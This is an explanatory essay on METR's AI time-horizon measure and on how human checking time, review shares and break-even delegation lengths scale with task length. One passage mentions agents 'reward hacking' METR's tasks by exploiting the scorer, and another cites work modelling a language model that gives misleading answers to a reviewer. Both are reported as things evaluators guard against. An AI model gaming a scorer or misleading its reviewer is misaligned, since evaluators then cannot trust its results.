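# How the cost of checking AI work grows with task length, and what 50 percent time horizons show

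## What a time horizon measures and what checking involves

A time horizon describes an AI system's ability in terms of how long tasks take people. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and it has since become a common way to report AI progress. Part of its appeal is that most people can picture a two-hour job, whereas an outsider learns very little from a score of 70 percent on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems).

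Someone who gives that two-hour job to an AI system then has to find out whether it succeeded. Checking, or verification, is the human time spent deciding whether an output is acceptable, not including time spent fixing any faults. Because of how METR calculates a time horizon, it contains no information about how long checking takes.

### How METR builds the number

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds (one asks which of four files is a shell script) and the longest take about 30 hours. METR hired professionals with around five years of relevant experience and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR researcher David Rein explained in a podcast interview,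 *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), that the geometric mean keeps the few people who take far longer than the rest from dominating the figure. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human timings.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a language model with software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. In the original study, each agent made about eight attempts per task. A program scores every attempt. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human performance, so every attempt counts as a success or a failure.

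The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Rearranged, the equation that Kwa and colleagues fitted comes to

odds of failure = (T/h)^k

where T is the task length, h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The odds of failure are the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding. When T equals h the odds are even, whatever k is.

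The 80 percent horizon, which METR also reports, pins k down. Success at 80 percent means odds of failure of one to four, and Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. A factor of four gives k = 1, a factor of five gives about 0.86 and a factor of six about 0.77. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. That is a factor of about 5.5, so k is a little over 0.8. The formula then predicts these success rates:

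| Task length | k = 0.77 | k = 0.86 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the horizon | 63% | 64% | 67% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Five times the horizon | 22% | 20% | 17% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. An agent succeeds on about 64 percent of tasks half as long as its 50 percent horizon, and still succeeds on roughly one in five tasks five times as long as the horizon. So the horizon is a poor guide to where checking can stop, because agents often fail on tasks well below it.

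### Where the numbers stand, and why they differ

The original study put the 50 percent horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of o3, from early 2025, at about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. Its earlier results page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited The Information and described the same update as showing tasks of about a work week, which would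 be closer to 40 hours. He also noted that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

Published time horizons for the same model can differ widely. METR first gave GPT-5 a horizon of 138 minutes. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected some faulty ones, the figure rose to 214 minutes. On a different benchmark, *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's first estimate. A horizon is always measured on a particular set of tasks, and AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others.

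The human completion times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged suite, METR had timed people on only five. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped METR's assumption that the human time for each task is known exactly. A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. This second correction matters because only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the longer tasks of the original study.

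The doubling time is more robust. It moved by less than 10 percent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, which makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. But those variations mostly concern the human times, and changing the tasks can have a larger effect. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR tended to give the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and that the public data cannot confirm or rule out.

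### Why there is no 99 percent horizon

For many jobs, a buyer would like to know the length of task that a system gets right 99 times in 100. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons for not reporting this 99 percent horizon. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and harder to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method and on broken tasks. If the scoring program wrongly failed every answer on two tasks in a hundred, a perfect agent would score 98 percent and have no 99 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues thought their data could not support even a 95 percent horizon.

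METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have doubled at almost the same rate. Even with similar growth, high-reliability horizons remain much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Taken at face value, the formula makes the 99 percent horizon 100 to 380 times shorter. With k in the range METR found in 2025, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of roughly four and a half to seven hours and a 99 percent horizon of 4 to 16 minutes.

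The estimate of 4 to 16 minutes deserves little trust. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but is close to METR's assumed straight line outside that range. Cutting a half-hour task to five minutes therefore improves reliability less than METR's formula implies, and the 4-to-16-minute estimate falls within the range where difficulty hardly changes.

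A 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest, or that every attempt at every task has a 50 percent chance of success. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Trying again after a failure can help only on tasks with mixed results, and the user does not know which tasks those are before anyone has checked the work.

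### Task length, running time, output size and checking time

METR's page says that the hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, not the time the AI spends working on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary with the setup and the company serving the model.

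Task length does not determine the size of the output. A week of debugging can end in a one-line fix, while an hour of generation can produce 10,000 lines of code. A reader who spent five seconds on each line would need almost 14 hours to read them all. The one-line fix takes seconds to read but can take much longer to check. If a test reliably reproduces the bug, the checker only has to run it. Otherwise, the checker may have to retrace much of the week's reasoning to know whether the change fixes the bug or hides it.

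A long task, as METR defines it, is typically a series of steps that depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem. An early error can spoil all the later steps, and a checker who looks at one step in isolation may well miss it. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. They could also check the answers in parallel, and a mistake in one answer would not affect the others.

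Two of METR's harder tasks show that the length of a task can be a poor guide to how long it takes to check. One, which Rein described to Filan, is to find a collision in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. A collision is a pair of different inputs for which the algorithm gives the same result. Finding one takes expertise and a good deal of time, but checking it only requires running the algorithm twice and comparing the results. The other task, which Kwa and colleagues rate at eight hours, is to make a tool that tests trading strategies on past data run 30 times faster while preserving all its functions. The speed can be checked by timing the tool, but it is harder to establish that every function still works, because a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of.

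Verifiability is the extent to which a person or program can quickly and reliably establish that an output is correct. A machine check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts or rejects an output without human judgment. It relies on a specification, the statement of what a correct output must satisfy, and doesn't test for anything the specification leaves out. These omissions can be substantial in ordinary software work. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that had passed the tests of one widely used benchmark.

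Rein told Filan that METR chose software tasks because the field bears on the risks METR worries about, AI developers concentrate on it, and a benchmark is much easier to run when a program can verify the outputs. Once someone has written the scoring program, checking another attempt takes almost no effort. METR's staff and software also search the runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent passes by exploiting the scorer, and several people review each suspicious run before METR publishes the results. The November update also included some judgment-heavy tasks, on which models still fell short of people. But the 27-hour figure describes work that can already be checked with little effort.

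### Review share and review exponent

The review share is checking time divided by task length, and it can be used to compare checking time across very different kinds of work. If a 10-hour task takes two hours to check, the review share is 20 percent.

The review share depends on whose hours are used to measure the task's length. METR times people who are new to the project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. A task that METR's method rates at 10 hours might therefore take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours. If that maintainer spends two hours checking the AI's version, the review share is 20 percent by METR's measure, but the maintainer saves no time.

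The review exponent describes how checking time grows as tasks get longer. It is the power b in

checking time = c × T^b

where c is a constant that depends on the kind of work. When b is 1, the review share stays the same at every length. Below 1 the share falls as tasks grow, and above 1 it rises. Small differences in b add up over a long stretch. Take the 10-hour task with its two-hour check and extend it to 160 hours, about a month of work. With b at 0.5, checking takes 8 hours. With b at 1 it takes 32 hours, and with b at 1.5 it takes 128.

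Measuring how checking time grows with lines of code or pages of text gives only part of b, because output may not grow in proportion to task length. If output grows as T^a and checking time grows as the size of the output to the power s, then b = a × s. For example, if reviewers needed the same time for every line (s = 1) and a task four times as long produced twice as much code (a = 0.5), the review exponent b would be 0.5.

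Each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the time needed to check a task at the horizon by 2^b, and on METR's latest figures the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. How useful longer horizons are to users therefore depends on how large b is in real work, how much it varies between kinds of work, and whether machine checks or AI checkers can lower it. If b is above 1, there is always some task length at which checking takes as long as doing the task. In the example with b at 1.5, that length is 250 hours.

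## When a worker that succeeds half the time saves labour

When an AI agent fails at a task, the user loses the time it took to find that out. If finding out is quick, an agent that fails half the time can still save a great deal of work. The arithmetic below shows how quick it has to be, assuming at first that the user checks every attempt in full and that checking always catches a failure.

### The break-even condition

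Let T be the task length, r the review share and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose the user lets the agent try once, checks the result and does the task by hand if the attempt failed. Checking takes rT hours whatever the outcome, and the work by hand adds T hours with probability 1 − p. The expected human time is

rT + (1 − p)T

Suppose a task would take the user T hours without the agent, checking the agent's work takes rT hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Using the agent saves time on average whenever r is less than p. For example, if a 10-hour task needs two hours of checking and the agent succeeds half the time, the user spends two hours checking and an average of five redoing the work, which saves three hours.

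The user could instead have the agent retry until an attempt passes. If each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, this takes 1/p attempts and rT/p hours of checking on average. That is also less than T whenever r is less than p. In the example, the user checks two attempts on average, which takes four hours and saves six.

Most people would give up after some number of failures, n, and do the task themselves. The expected saving is then

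T × (1 − (1 − p)^n) × (1 − r/p)

The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the n attempts succeeds, so it is always positive. The second is positive only when r is less than p, the break-even point. More retries therefore increase the saving when r is below p and the loss when r is above it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time OpenAI's models could save professionals, using equivalent formulas that also count the AI's running time. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compare an AI's output with a professional's without being told which is which. On the 220 tasks used for the estimate, professionals needed 404 minutes on average and reviewers 109 minutes, a review share of 27 percent. GPT-4o beat the professional only 12.5 percent of the time. Trying it once and then redoing failures would take about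 15 percent longer than working without it, and retrying until it succeeded would take more than twice as long. o4-mini won 29 percent of the time, just above the review share, and would save about 2 percent of the professional's time. GPT-5 won 39 percent of the time and would save 11 percent with one try, or 28 percent with unlimited retries.

Beating an experienced professional is a demanding definition of success. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, they rated only about 29 percent bad or catastrophic, and most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". A user who accepts anything usable would therefore accept about four outputs in five, and one round of delegation would save more than half the time. The review times are also only a rough guide, because the reviewers were ranking outputs against each other, and deciding whether a single output is good enough could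 be faster or slower.

### When the same tasks keep failing

The calculation for retries depends on each attempt having the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, a user who keeps retrying a task it always fails will never finish. Checking one attempt and doing the task by hand if it failed still saves three hours on average in the 10-hour example, because half of first attempts still succeed. Each retry before giving up adds two hours to the half of tasks that the agent always fails, with no benefit.

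Real agents are somewhere in between. METR found that tasks split roughly into thirds for GPT-5: those it always completes, those it never completes and mixed ones. If attempts at the mixed tasks succeed half the time, first attempts succeed half the time overall. A task that has failed once is twice as likely to be one that GPT-5 never completes as a mixed one, so a second attempt has a 17 percent chance of success. After two failures, the chance drops to 10 percent.

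An attempt is worth checking only if the review share is below that attempt's chance of success. With a review share of 20 percent, the user in this example should delegate every task once and do the failures by hand, because even one retry loses time.

For this reason, the 28 percent saving that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for GPT-5 with unlimited retries is probably too high. However, they note that professionals can improve their instructions after seeing a failure and review faster as they get to know the task, both of which would increase the saving.

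### How long a task can be

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so for any review share there is a longest task worth delegating. This is the break-even length. On METR's curve, where the odds of failure are (T/h)^k and h is the 50 percent horizon, setting p equal to r gives

break-even length = h × ((1 − r)/r)^(1/k)

If the 80 percent horizon is one fifth of the 50 percent horizon, k is about 0.86. The break-even length is then five times the 50 percent horizon when the review share is 20 percent, equal to it when the share is 50 percent, and one fifth of it when the share is 80 percent. For the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, those lengths are 135, 27 and 5.4 hours. The 50 percent horizon therefore understates how useful an agent is when its work is quick to check and overstates it when checking is slow.

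The saving is zero at the break-even length and grows as tasks get shorter. With a 20 percent review share, delegating once saves 30 percent of the time on tasks at the horizon and 44 percent on tasks half as long.

These figures assume the review share is the same at every task length, but it may well grow with length. They also depend on the ratio between the two horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists six models released between November 2025 and April 2026 whose 80 percent horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has the largest gap, with a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry estimates that errors in the task lengths account for part of that gap. Correcting for them gave Opus 4.6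 a 50 percent horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, which reduces the ratio to about six.

With a 20 percent review share, the uncorrected figures imply a break-even length of more than 120 hours, and the corrected figures imply about 46 hours. Barry considered the correction very uncertain. Both lengths are several times the horizon, and both are extrapolations, because no task in METR's suite at the time was longer than 30 hours.

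### The cost of running the AI

Computing costs raise the success rate that a user needs. If one AI run costs a fraction m of what a person would be paid for the task, and checkers earn the same hourly rate, delegation saves money when

r + m < p

In METR's public data, the median successful run on tasks near a model's 50 percent horizon costs about 3 percent as much as human labour. This estimate multiplies the amount of text each run processed by public prices. The percentage has not risen as models have improved. Successful runs may cost less than the average attempt, and counting failures raises the figure for some models, but it generally stays well below the cost of human labour.

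In other estimates, the hourly cost is much higher and rises exponentially. These estimates divide the budget allowed for each task by the 50 percent horizon, which exaggerates the cost of a typical task. The budget has to cover the longest tasks that an agent completes, and these can be several times longer than its horizon. For example, the one-to-two-hour tasks that GPT-5 completed typically cost $1.29 each, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

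At 3 percent, the cost of computing makes little difference to tasks that people check. It lowers the break-even length for a 20 percent review share from 5 horizons to about 4.1. It matters much more when a machine check brings the review share close to zero, because it is then almost the only limit on how often a user can retry.

### Errors that get through

Checkers miss things. Let d be the share of failures that they catch, and let L be the cost of a missed failure as a multiple of the task length. A missed failure that later takes 50 hours to put right after a 10-hour task has an L of 5. For a user who delegates once, the expected cost now includes redoing the failures that were caught and paying for those that were not. Delegation saves time when

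r < p − (1 − p)(1 − d)(L − 1)

The same condition holds for a user who retries until an attempt passes inspection, if the attempts are independent. If a missed failure creates as much work as redoing the task, L is 1 and the original condition applies. If it creates more, the review share has to be lower.

Missed failures can make a large difference. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and checkers catch 90 percent of its failures. If each missed failure causes a loss equal to five times the labour of the task, the highest review share at which delegation saves labour falls from 50 percent to 30 percent. If the loss is ten times the labour, the limit falls to 5 percent. With a review share of 20 percent, the break-even length falls from 5 horizons to 1.4 for the fivefold loss and 0.7 for the tenfold loss.

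A user who relies on tests alone may catch far fewer than 90 percent of failures. If maintainers would reject half of the work that passes the tests, as with the pull requests that METR examined, an agent at its 50 percent horizon would produce acceptable work only a quarter of the time. If review took 20 percent as long as doing the task by hand, using the agent would then save almost no labour.

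The basic condition is somewhat too strict on AI because it ignores that people also make mistakes and that firms often review their work. For example, if checking a colleague's work would take 10 percent of the task's length, an agent that succeeds half the time breaks even when reviewing its work takes 55 percent of that length, instead of 50.

The user can also skip checking. This takes no work up front, but each failure causes a loss equal to L times the work of doing the task by hand, so it is better than working by hand only when (1 − p)L is less than 1. If that loss is 50 times the work of the task, the agent has to succeed more than 98 percent of the time.

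Checking becomes less worthwhile as agents improve, because there are fewer failures to find. Suppose a missed failure adds five times the labour of the task, a check takes 20 percent of the task's labour, and checkers catch 90 percent of failures. Checking then saves much more labour than it takes when the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, but takes slightly more than it saves when the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time.

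*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice for workers who decide both how much to delegate and how hard to check. More effort spent checking finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task. Delegating everything or nothing is nearly always best, because the expected benefit changes linearly with the share delegated. A small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can therefore cause an abrupt shift from doing the work by hand to delegating it, or from checking the AI's output to accepting it unread.

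Those switches can harm an employer even when they suit the worker. In one illustration, Huang and colleagues set the loss from a failure at 6 units for the worker and 12 for the institution. A worker who bears only part of the loss has less reason to check, and a better AI can weaken that reason further. For some workers in the model, improving the AI makes the institution worse off. This result comes from theory, not workplace observation, but it means a firm cannot assume its staff will check as much as it would like.

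### How success falls with length

All of the break-even lengths so far use METR's logistic curve. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simpler account in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. One reason to expect this is that long tasks consist of many steps, and an agent that fails at any of them fails the task. Success then halves with each additional horizon of length:

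p = 2^(−T/h)

The 50 percent horizon is the half-life of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible version, the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use to study when machines break down or patients die. It can be written as

p = 2^(−(T/h)^κ)

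The failure rate is constant when κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and declines as tasks lengthen when κ is below 1. Hamilton refitted METR's results and found κ below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. For people, κ was about 0.37. Ord has since accepted that the failure rate probably declines.

Hamilton suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting their own errors, so that someone who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later. Alternatively, tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. The longest tasks that an agent completes would then tend to be the easier ones, and the failure rate would appear to decline even if it were constant within each task. METR's data cover success across separate tasks but not when an agent goes wrong within one, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

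The choice of curve changes the break-even length considerably, as the following table shows in multiples of the 50 percent horizon:

| Review share | Logistic (k = 0.86) | Constant failure rate | Weibull (κ = 0.6) | Weibull (κ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The curves all give 50 percent success at the horizon by construction, but they diverge for shorter and longer tasks. The choice of curve matters most for work that is almost free to check. With a perfect machine check and runs that cost 3 percent as much as human labour, a user could profitably delegate tasks up to 5 times the horizon under a constant failure rate, 15 times under the Weibull curve with κ at 0.6, and 57 times under the logistic curve. These figures assume that retries are independent and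 that runs on very long tasks stay as cheap as those near the horizon, so even the lowest may be optimistic.

Hamilton found that the existing data are not enough to choose between the logistic and Weibull curves. Each fitted better for seven models, and the overall comparison slightly favoured the logistic. The curves also give different predictions for very short tasks, where users might hope to skip checking. For the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 1,200 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, compared with about 200 times for the logistic curve and 70 for a constant failure rate.

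*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, argues that METR overstates its 80 percent horizons by roughly a factor of ten, because those horizons describe a task of typical difficulty. But METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of each length, including unusually hard tasks, so its figures already come close to an average over difficulty. A user deciding whether to delegate a task of unknown difficulty needs that average.

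### Does a long horizon mean useful work?

When METR published its first time horizons, the best models had horizons of about an hour. Yet people were still writing emails, most of which take less than an hour. The research organisation Epoch AI gave three reasons why hour-long horizons had not automated hour-long work.

The first reason was that horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that typically take people under two minutes, the best systems at the time scored a little over 40 percent, compared with about 73 percent for people. The second reason, Epoch AI argued, was that real tasks often require success rates of 95 percent or more, at which the horizon is far shorter than an hour.

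The break-even condition weakens this second argument when work is easy to check. Someone who can tell in 20 seconds whether a draft email is good can tolerate many bad drafts. High reliability is essential where checking is slow or missed errors have serious consequences.

Epoch AI's third reason explains the email case better. The AI often doesn't know what the user said in an earlier conversation, whether the user wants the job on offer or when they are free. The user has to supply this information, which takes time in addition to checking. If a five-minute email takes three minutes to explain and one minute to check, the AI has to succeed in more than 80 percent of cases to save the user time. For repeated work, the user can explain the task once and reuse the instructions.

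Thomas Kwa's note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), makes some of the same points. Kwa wrote that a 50 percent horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks that are hard to verify and need high reliability are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. In the terms used above, unchecked delegation breaks even at 98 percent when a failure costs 50 times as much as the task.

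Kwa also argued that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent might need half as many interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. To find the actual speed-up, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and doing parts of the work themselves.

A more optimistic argument is that if agents can do tasks at their horizon for about 3 percent of the cost of human labour, companies can cap spending on each attempt, retry the failures they identify and still profit. By this reasoning, automation should arrive roughly when METR's trend implies. The horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, even when only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the cost of human labour are counted.

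This is good evidence that computing costs are not holding back automation, but companies still have to find the failures. For a 10-hour task that takes a person two hours to check, the checking costs almost seven times as much as the AI run. The argument is strongest for tasks that a program can check, which are also the kind METR measures.

Evidence from ordinary work in late 2026 is less favourable than benchmark results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolation gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate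 and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a separate index of AI capabilities, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The same calculation can still be applied to the internal figures. If OpenAI's 50 percent horizon on such work is five times its 80 percent horizon, the 50 percent horizon is about an hour. With a 20 percent review share, the break-even length would be about five hours, compared with 135 hours on METR's benchmark.

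## Theories of how checking effort grows with the task

The break-even lengths above assume a review exponent of 1. Some theoretical arguments support that exponent, while others support a higher or lower one. The choice makes a large difference for month-long tasks.

### The case for proportional growth

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) treats a task as a series of small decisions and asks how human effort grows with the number of decisions when an agent does the work. This effort consists of specifying what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting errors and decomposing the task into pieces the agent can handle.

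Specification grows with the task because the agent cannot guess what the user wants on some fraction of the decisions, which Liang calls novel. If one decision in ten is novel, a task with twice as many decisions needs twice as many instructions. Verification grows because a longer task produces more output, and any meaningful check has to look at some fraction of it. Correction grows because small errors accumulate and the agent drifts from what the user intended. To keep the drift within a fixed tolerance, the user has to step in at regular intervals, and a task twice as long has twice as many intervals. Liang adds decomposition as a fourth proportional term without a separate argument for it.

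Better agents reduce the checking effort per decision but leave the exponent at 1. Suppose the user wants each unchecked stretch of work to have at least an 80 percent chance of being right. If the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, the user has to check its work every 4 steps. At 99 percent, the user can check every 22 steps. The better agent needs less than a fifth as many checks, but for both agents, a task twice as long needs about twice as many.

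The model makes five explicit assumptions. Decisions are independent, so settling one does not settle others. Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction is constant. Checking requires someone to inspect the output. Users know from the start what they want. The agent does not learn during the task.

Liang also considers what happens when these assumptions fail. Without independence, the exponent could fall somewhat below 1. An agent that learned during the task might need instructions that grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Machine checks could keep verification effort constant regardless of length. The other two assumptions matter less to the result, because effort stays at least proportional to length even if novelty is a matter of degree or users discover what they want only by reacting to partial results.

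Liang admits that linearity is "assumed into the model" and calls the derivation bookkeeping. Liang does claim to derive that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or does not grow at all. But this too follows from adding up four proportional terms, and Liang calls it the prediction most likely to be wrong.

The paper's simulations cannot settle how effort grows with task length. Liang simulated four combinations of agent and task, with 10 to 5,000 decisions per task, and found exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. Exponents near 1 were almost inevitable because the program assigns a fixed amount of effort to checking each decision. The results can be worked out by hand. When 80 percent of decisions are novel, specification takes 0.8 units per decision, checking 0.05 and correction 1.14, for a total of 1.99, the figure reported from the simulation.

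The simulations show how much the effort per decision can vary. With 30 percent of decisions novel, a more capable agent that corrects most of its own errors cuts human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36. But neither the simulations nor the outside studies that Liang cites can show whether a decision is harder to check when it is one of 5,000 instead of one of 10. In one of those studies, a METR trial from 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without, but that result doesn't show how checking time changes with task length.

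Proportional growth is still a sensible starting point. We would expect it if a reviewer reads everything once, at a steady speed, and can judge each part on its own.

### Why longer work could take disproportionately long to check

Parts that are correct on their own can fail together. For example, one part of a program might store prices in dollars while another reads them as cents. A piece of work with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 20 parts make 190 pairs and 40 parts make 780. Liang uses the same formula for people, following the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that larger teams spend disproportionately more time coordinating.

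If a reviewer spends 1.6 hours on each 8-hour part of a task and five minutes on each pair of parts, a 20-part task takes about 48 hours to check and a 40-part task takes about 129. Doubling the task's length multiplies checking time by 2.7, so checking time grows roughly as length to the power of 1.4. The exponent would approach 2 for still longer tasks.

In well-organised work, though, most pairs of parts interact little. If each part connects to only four others, 20 parts have 40 connections and 40 parts have 80, so the time spent checking connections is again proportional to the size of the task. How much interactions raise the exponent therefore depends on how the work is designed.

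Early errors also add to checking time because later work depends on them. If an agent misreads a dataset on the first day, all the later analysis can be consistent and still wrong. Once someone fixes the mistake, the reviewer has to check the later work again. Suppose one part of a task in ten contains an error, and every fix means rechecking everything after it. A task with 20 parts contains two errors on average, each about halfway through, so the reviewer makes about 20 extra checks, or 40 in total. A task with 40 parts contains four errors, which add about 80 checks, for a total of 120. Checking time therefore triples when the task doubles in length, which is an exponent of about 1.6.

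Checking each part before the agent starts the next one avoids most of this, but the agent has to wait. Early errors can shorten the review, because a reviewer who only has to accept or reject the work can stop at the first fatal flaw. A failed attempt may therefore take less time to check than a good one.

The reviewer also has to understand what the agent did. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses handing research tasks to agents, argues that checking becomes relatively harder as tasks become more complex. People who do the work themselves come to understand it as they go. A reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning afterwards, check each step against it and decide whether any departures are harmless.

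This explains well why review shares can be high, but it isn't enough to put the exponent above 1, because tracing twice as many steps should take about twice as long. The steps would also have to become harder to follow as the work grows, perhaps because the reviewer has forgotten the beginning by the time they reach the end. Dividing the review among several people does not remove the effort of reconstruction. As *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out, an author structures an argument once but every reader has to reconstruct it.

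Finally, longer work gives the reviewer more chances to miss something. Suppose one pass catches 90 percent of errors and a second pass catches 90 percent of the rest. A task ten times as long contains ten times as many errors, so the reviewer needs the second pass to keep the number of missed errors the same. Checking then takes 20 times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.3. The next tenfold increase in length requires a third pass and has an exponent of about 1.2.

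*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a related problem, in which a person checks a language model's claim over several rounds and the model may give misleading answers. For a fixed total effort, more rounds leave less effort for each one. In the paper's example, a review that meets the required standard can have at most four rounds with 20 units of effort and at most ten with 180. Effort therefore grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power of 2.4. This exponent applies to rounds of review, not hours of work, and it depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

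### Redoing the work or splitting it up

A reviewer who is able to do the task can always stop checking and do it. This caps the review share at about 100 percent, however high the exponent. The table shows when an 8-hour task with a 20 percent review share would reach the cap if it grew:

| Review exponent | Share at 40 hours | Share at 160 hours | Length at which the share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
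| 1.3 | 32% | 49% | about 1,700 hours |
| 1.5 | 45% | 89% | 200 hours |
| 2 | 100% | 100% (capped) | 40 hours |

The cap limits the user's losses but does not make delegation worthwhile, because at a review share of 100 percent the user saves nothing even if the agent always succeeds. The cap also applies only to reviewers who can do the work themselves, and on the longer tasks in METR's original study, skilled people succeeded in only about half of their attempts.

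Redoing the work may not show whether the agent was right, either. Huang and colleagues count independent recomputation among the deeper forms of checking, which take more effort, and it is a good test of a calculation. But two sound designs for the same program may differ greatly, so someone still has to judge the agent's design on its merits. Matching results can also both be wrong. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) pointed out in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that repeating a computation does not help if its implementation has a systematic error.

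Splitting the work is more useful when the parts are separable. Checking twenty 8-hour parts takes 32 hours at a review share of 20 percent, while checking the same 160 hours of work as one piece takes about 79 hours with an exponent of 1.3. Splitting therefore saves about 47 hours, minus the time the reviewer spends making sure that the parts fit together. The saving disappears at about 15 minutes per pair if all 190 pairs of parts need attention, or about 70 minutes per pair if only 40 do. Defining the parts also takes human time, although it isn't checking.

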